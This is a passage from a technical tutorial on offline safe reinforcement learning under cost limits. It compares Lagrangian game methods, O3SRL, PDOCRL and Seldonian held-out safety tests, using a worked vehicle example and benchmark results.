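- In world A, going very fast costs 4 per step.
- In world B, going very fast costs nothing.

A log from this driver, however long, is equally likely in both worlds, so a method that uses only the log must give the same answer in both. Suppose it certifies as safe a policy that goes very fast on 20% of steps and slow on the rest. The policy's cost is zero in world B but 0.8 in world A, where it exceeds the limit of 0.3.

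Knowledge from outside the dataset can help. If the cost of a step can never exceed 10, going very fast on 1% of steps adds at most 0.1 to the average cost. The guarantee then depends on that cap as well as on the data.

### A game between a learner and a multiplier

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, treat the constrained problem as a game. One player chooses a policy to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and the other chooses $\lambda$ to penalise violations. Each round has four steps:

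1. Train a policy on the log with fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly fits a critic to Bellman targets, using $r-\lambda c$ as the reward.
2. Estimate that policy's reward and cost with fitted Q evaluation, which does the same for a fixed policy.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the estimated cost exceeds the limit, and lower it otherwise.
4. Average all the policies so far, and stop if the estimated gap between the two players' best replies to the averages is at most $\omega$.

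With one cost limit, the update in the third step is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=B\,\frac{\lambda_t e^{K_I z_t}}{\lambda_t e^{K_I z_t}+B-\lambda_t},\qquad z_t=\hat C(\pi_t)-\hat c,$$

where $B$ is a cap on $\lambda$ and $K_I$ is the step size. (The published algorithm has a minus sign in the exponents, which would lower $\lambda$ after a violation and contradicts the paper's own description of the game.)

The theorem shows that the averaged policy is nearly optimal and nearly within the limit, provided that some policy is strictly within the limit. It also requires two stronger assumptions. The data must cover every sequence of policies the learner could follow, because the algorithm evaluates many policies before it stops. The critic's function class must also contain the Bellman backup of every function in it, a condition called *Bellman completeness*.

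The bound on the discounted cost is roughly

$$\hat c+\frac{2(\bar R+\omega)}{B}+\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}}\;\epsilon_Q .$$

Here $\bar R$ bounds the main objective, $\epsilon_Q$ is the critic's fitting error, and $C_{\text{all}}$ is a concentrability coefficient for all policies. The middle term comes from a lemma in the appendix and shrinks as $B$ grows. The main theorem has a looser term that never falls below twice the bound on the constraint cost, so the lemma is more useful.

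For the vehicle with its two logged settings, $C_{\text{all}}$ is 5. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of the square root is about 995. Keeping the last term below 3, a tenth of the discounted limit of 30, requires a fitting error below about 0.0013. Even if the values never exceeded 1, the theorem would then require at least 2.8 billion logged steps. This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't predict how much data a real problem needs, but it does show how the error grows with the horizon and with poor coverage.

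In practice, far less data was enough on two test problems. For an 8-by-8 grid of ice with holes, Le and colleagues logged 5,000 trajectories and allowed a 10% chance of falling in. The returned policy met this limit and reached the goal about as well as an online learner that ignored safety. The second problem was a car-racing game played from raw pixels, with about 94,000 logged steps and limits on braking and on distance from the lane centre. The averaged policy broke the braking limit in the first few rounds and then met both limits. A different offline algorithm, trained once with each of the same values of $\lambda$, did not give acceptable results on the constraints.

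### Why the average can be safe when the last policy is not

The theorem applies to the average of all the trained policies. Running this average means drawing one policy at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. Its expected cost is the average of the individual policies' expected costs, so low-cost policies can offset high-cost ones.

In the vehicle example, the average policy meets the limit because it drives fast in only about 30% of episodes. But if training stops on a round where the policy always drives fast, the last policy breaks the limit. BCQ-Lag has the same problem because its multiplier oscillates.

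The averaged policy also has a worse tail of total costs than a policy that randomises at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the step-by-step policy has a total cost near 300 in almost every episode, while the averaged policy's total is zero in 70% of episodes and about 1,000 in the other 30%.

In principle, with one cost limit and accurate estimates, no more than two of the trained policies need to be stored, because a mixture of them can do as well as any larger mixture. For the vehicle, the mixture picks the always-slow policy with probability 0.7 and the always-fast policy with probability 0.3. Le and colleagues also suggest keeping the single policy with the best estimates, but in this example that policy always goes slow.

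### A cheaper version of the game

The main practical difficulty is repeated off-policy evaluation. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count four evaluations and two full training runs in every round of the earlier method. Their method, O3SRL, uses one training run per round and picks $\lambda$ from a short list, such as 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5.

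It chooses $\lambda$ from the list with EXP3, an algorithm for making repeated choices when only the chosen option's result is known. Each round trains a policy on the reward $r-\lambda(c-\hat c)$, where $\hat c$ is the per-step limit on the cost $c$. EXP3 then lowers the probability of choosing that $\lambda$ again if the policy scored highly, because $\lambda$ is chosen to minimize the score.

The theorem puts the averaged policy and multiplier within the following distance of the solution to the game, up to constant factors:

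$$\epsilon_{\text{offline}}(n)+\sqrt{K/T}+1/K .$$

The first term is the error of the offline learner with $n$ samples, $K$ is the number of values on the list, and $T$ is the number of rounds. The theorem assumes that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for each reward it receives, which depends on coverage. It also assumes an unbiased estimate of each policy's value, but obtaining one from a log is off-policy evaluation, the problem that the method is meant to avoid.

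The vehicle example suggests another gap in the argument. If each round trains the policy fully, the per-step scores for the five values above are 2, 1.375, 1.75, 2.125 and 2.5. EXP3 would come to favour $\lambda=1.25$, and the vehicle would nearly always go slow. If the values were instead 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6, the lowest score would be at 0.9, and the vehicle would nearly always go fast, at more than three times the limit. EXP3's usual guarantee requires each round's scores to be independent of the option drawn in that round. O3SRL trains the policy for the value it has just drawn, which breaks this condition.

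The version that Chemingui and colleagues tested differs from the one in the theorem in two ways. It makes only ten gradient updates per round, so a single draw of $\lambda$ barely changes the policy, which should reduce the problem just described. It also returns the last policy, while the theorem covers only the average.

The results were nevertheless strong. On eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a strict limit of 5 per episode, O3SRL's average cost was within the limit on all eight:

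| Method | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|
| O3SRL | 8 of 8 |
| FISOR | 6 of 8 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 1 of 8 |
| COptiDICE | 1 of 8 |

O3SRL had the highest reward of any safe method on two of the tasks. It met the limit of 10 on six of seven further tasks in Safety-Gymnasium.

These averages can also hide an unsafe policy. On DroneRun, O3SRL's normalised cost was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three training runs. Costs can't be negative, so two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit. A user who trained only once could have got the third policy.

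### Guarantees that need only one good policy in the data

A dataset cannot realistically cover every policy. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives the example of autonomous driving, where the data usually come from human drivers and cover only what those drivers did. A weaker condition, *single-policy concentrability*, requires the data to cover just one good policy.

Methods that solve for a stationary distribution suit this condition, because they don't have to evaluate every policy tried along the way. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for PRO-RL, which has no cost limit and solves nearly the same penalised linear program as OptiDICE. The guarantee requires the data to cover the solution and the function classes to contain the solution's weights $w$ and state values $\nu$, but it doesn't require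 Bellman completeness.

This proof requires the penalty for leaving the data. Zhan and colleagues describe a fork where both turns can lead to the same reward, but after a right turn only one of two actions earns it. The log includes the right turn but neither of the actions that follow. Without the penalty, the method may turn right even with unlimited data, and nothing in the log then indicates which action earns the reward. The penalty makes the method turn left, where the log covers what comes next.

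The method needs a large number of samples. Halving the error relative to the best penalised policy takes about 16 times as much data, and halving it relative to the true optimum takes about 64 times as much. If the data don't cover an optimal policy, the user can cap the weights. The guarantee then holds relative to the best policy whose concentrability is below the cap.

A cost limit adds a difficulty, because adjusting $\lambda$ normally requires cost estimates for intermediate policies that the data may not cover. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, extended a partial-coverage method to constraints for problems with a linear structure. Ko and colleagues then allowed general function classes with an algorithm called PDOCRL. With high probability, its reward is at most $\epsilon_n$ below the optimum and its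 cost at most $\epsilon_n$ above the limit, where

$$\epsilon_n\approx C^*\sqrt{\frac{\log(\cdot)}{n}}$$

and $C^*$ is an upper bound on the concentrability of an optimal safe policy. The logarithm depends on the size of the function classes and the confidence level. Doubling $C^*$ therefore requires about four times as much data for the same error.

The user must know $C^*$ in advance, although it depends on a policy that nobody has found yet. Some policy must also have a cost strictly below the limit. The critic's function class must contain certain combinations of the reward and cost values of every policy under consideration, so the theorem assumes less about the data but still makes a strong assumption about the critic. As in the game, the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from all the rounds. To keep the cost under the original limit, a user would also have to lower the limit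 given to the algorithm by $\epsilon_n$.

In the same work, Ko and colleagues prove that the last step of COptiDICE, which trains the policy by weighted imitation, can return a suboptimal policy with constant probability, even when the weights would give the right policy with unlimited data. For the vehicle, the correct weights are 1.5 for fast and 0.875 for slow. If 26 of 100 logged steps happen to be fast instead of 20, weighted imitation produces a policy that goes fast 37.6% of the time, which is over the limit. PDOCRL avoids this step by optimising the policy directly.

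PDOCRL kept its average cost within the limit on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with a mean normalised cost of 0.30. But its mean reward was only 0.30, compared with 0.52 for imitating safe trajectories, and its reward was 0.10 or less on four tasks. A variant that extracted the policy from the weights did worse, with a mean cost of 1.96 and a mean reward of −0.22.

### Testing the policy on held-out data

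Another approach lets any algorithm propose a policy and puts the guarantee in a separate test. Thomas et al. (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms designed in this way Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines the undesirable behaviour, and the designer must produce an algorithm that avoids it with high probability. For a cost limit, the requirement is

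$$\Pr\big(V_C(\hat\pi)\le\hat c\ \text{ or no policy is returned}\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability is over the random dataset and $\delta$ might be 5%.

The algorithm trains a candidate policy on one part of the log and uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns no policy.

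The held-out data weren't used to choose the candidate policy, so they don't bias the test in its favour, whereas COptiDICE computes its upper bound from the same data it uses to choose the policy. A bad critic can still produce a bad candidate, but a valid test will usually reject it.

The cost of this protection is that the test also rejects many safe policies. The table gives approximate numbers of independent held-out steps for the vehicle, assuming that the driver's action probabilities are known and the test has 95% confidence:

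| Share fast (and true cost) | Reward per step | Steps for a 50% chance of passing | Steps for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 100 | 310 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 610 | 1,930 |
| 28% | 1.28 | 4,770 | 15,100 |
| 30% | 1.30 | never | never |

The optimal policy is exactly at the 0.30 limit, so it passes the test only about 5% of the time, however much data there is. It is therefore worth aiming below the limit from the start, with a larger margin when there is less test data.

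The test still depends on off-policy evaluation. With many states and long episodes, the variance of importance sampling can be so large that almost no policy passes. A critic's estimate has lower variance, but it can be wrong in ways that held-out data don't correct.

A safety test can miss the cost of actions that are absent from the dataset. The earlier policy that goes very fast on 20% of steps and slow on the rest has weights of 1 for slow steps and 0 for fast ones. Its estimated cost is therefore zero, and it would pass easily, although its true cost is 0.8. The weights average 0.8 instead of 1, which is a warning sign that some of the policy's actions are missing from the data. A valid test would have to assign the missing 20% the highest possible cost.

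The researchers applied the framework to insulin dosing for diabetes, among other problems. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to test that algorithm on real people.

### Choosing settings without a simulator

The same idea applies to choosing COptiDICE's $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, the gains that control $\lambda$, and the checkpoint to deploy. Each combination produces a different candidate policy. A user without a simulator could split the log into three sets of whole trajectories, since steps within a trajectory are related. The user would train the candidates on the first set, select one by its estimated reward and cost on the second, and test only that policy, once, on the third.

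Testing every candidate on the third part would weaken the guarantee. If 20 policies were all just over the limit and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Results from the same data are not independent, but the risk still grows with the number of candidates. Dividing the 5% by 20 restores the guarantee. For the vehicle that goes fast 25% of the time, this raises the number of steps needed for a 50% chance of passing from 610 to about 1,770.

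Benchmark studies often use the simulator instead, as Liu, Kim, Li and their respective colleagues did. Chemingui and colleagues object to treating $\lambda$ as a fixed setting because choosing it would normally require running the trained policies. But they justify their own settings, including the largest $\lambda$ on the list, with costs measured in the simulator:

| Largest λ allowed | Tasks within the limit | Normalised cost on DroneCircle | Reward on DroneCircle |
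|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 8 | 13.32 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 8 of 8 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 8 of 8 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

They also state that any positive maximum gives an equivalent problem in theory, but the vehicle is a counterexample. With a maximum of 0.5, going fast is the better choice at every permitted $\lambda$, so the cost stays at 1.

Changing $\lambda$ every 100 gradient updates instead of every 10 also increased the normalised cost on DroneCircle from 0.23 to 4.87. An offline user might notice that the maximum $\lambda$ is too low if training keeps setting $\lambda$ to the largest value on the list. There is no equally simple sign that $\lambda$ is changing too slowly, so the user would have to rely on estimated costs to choose between 10 updates and 100.
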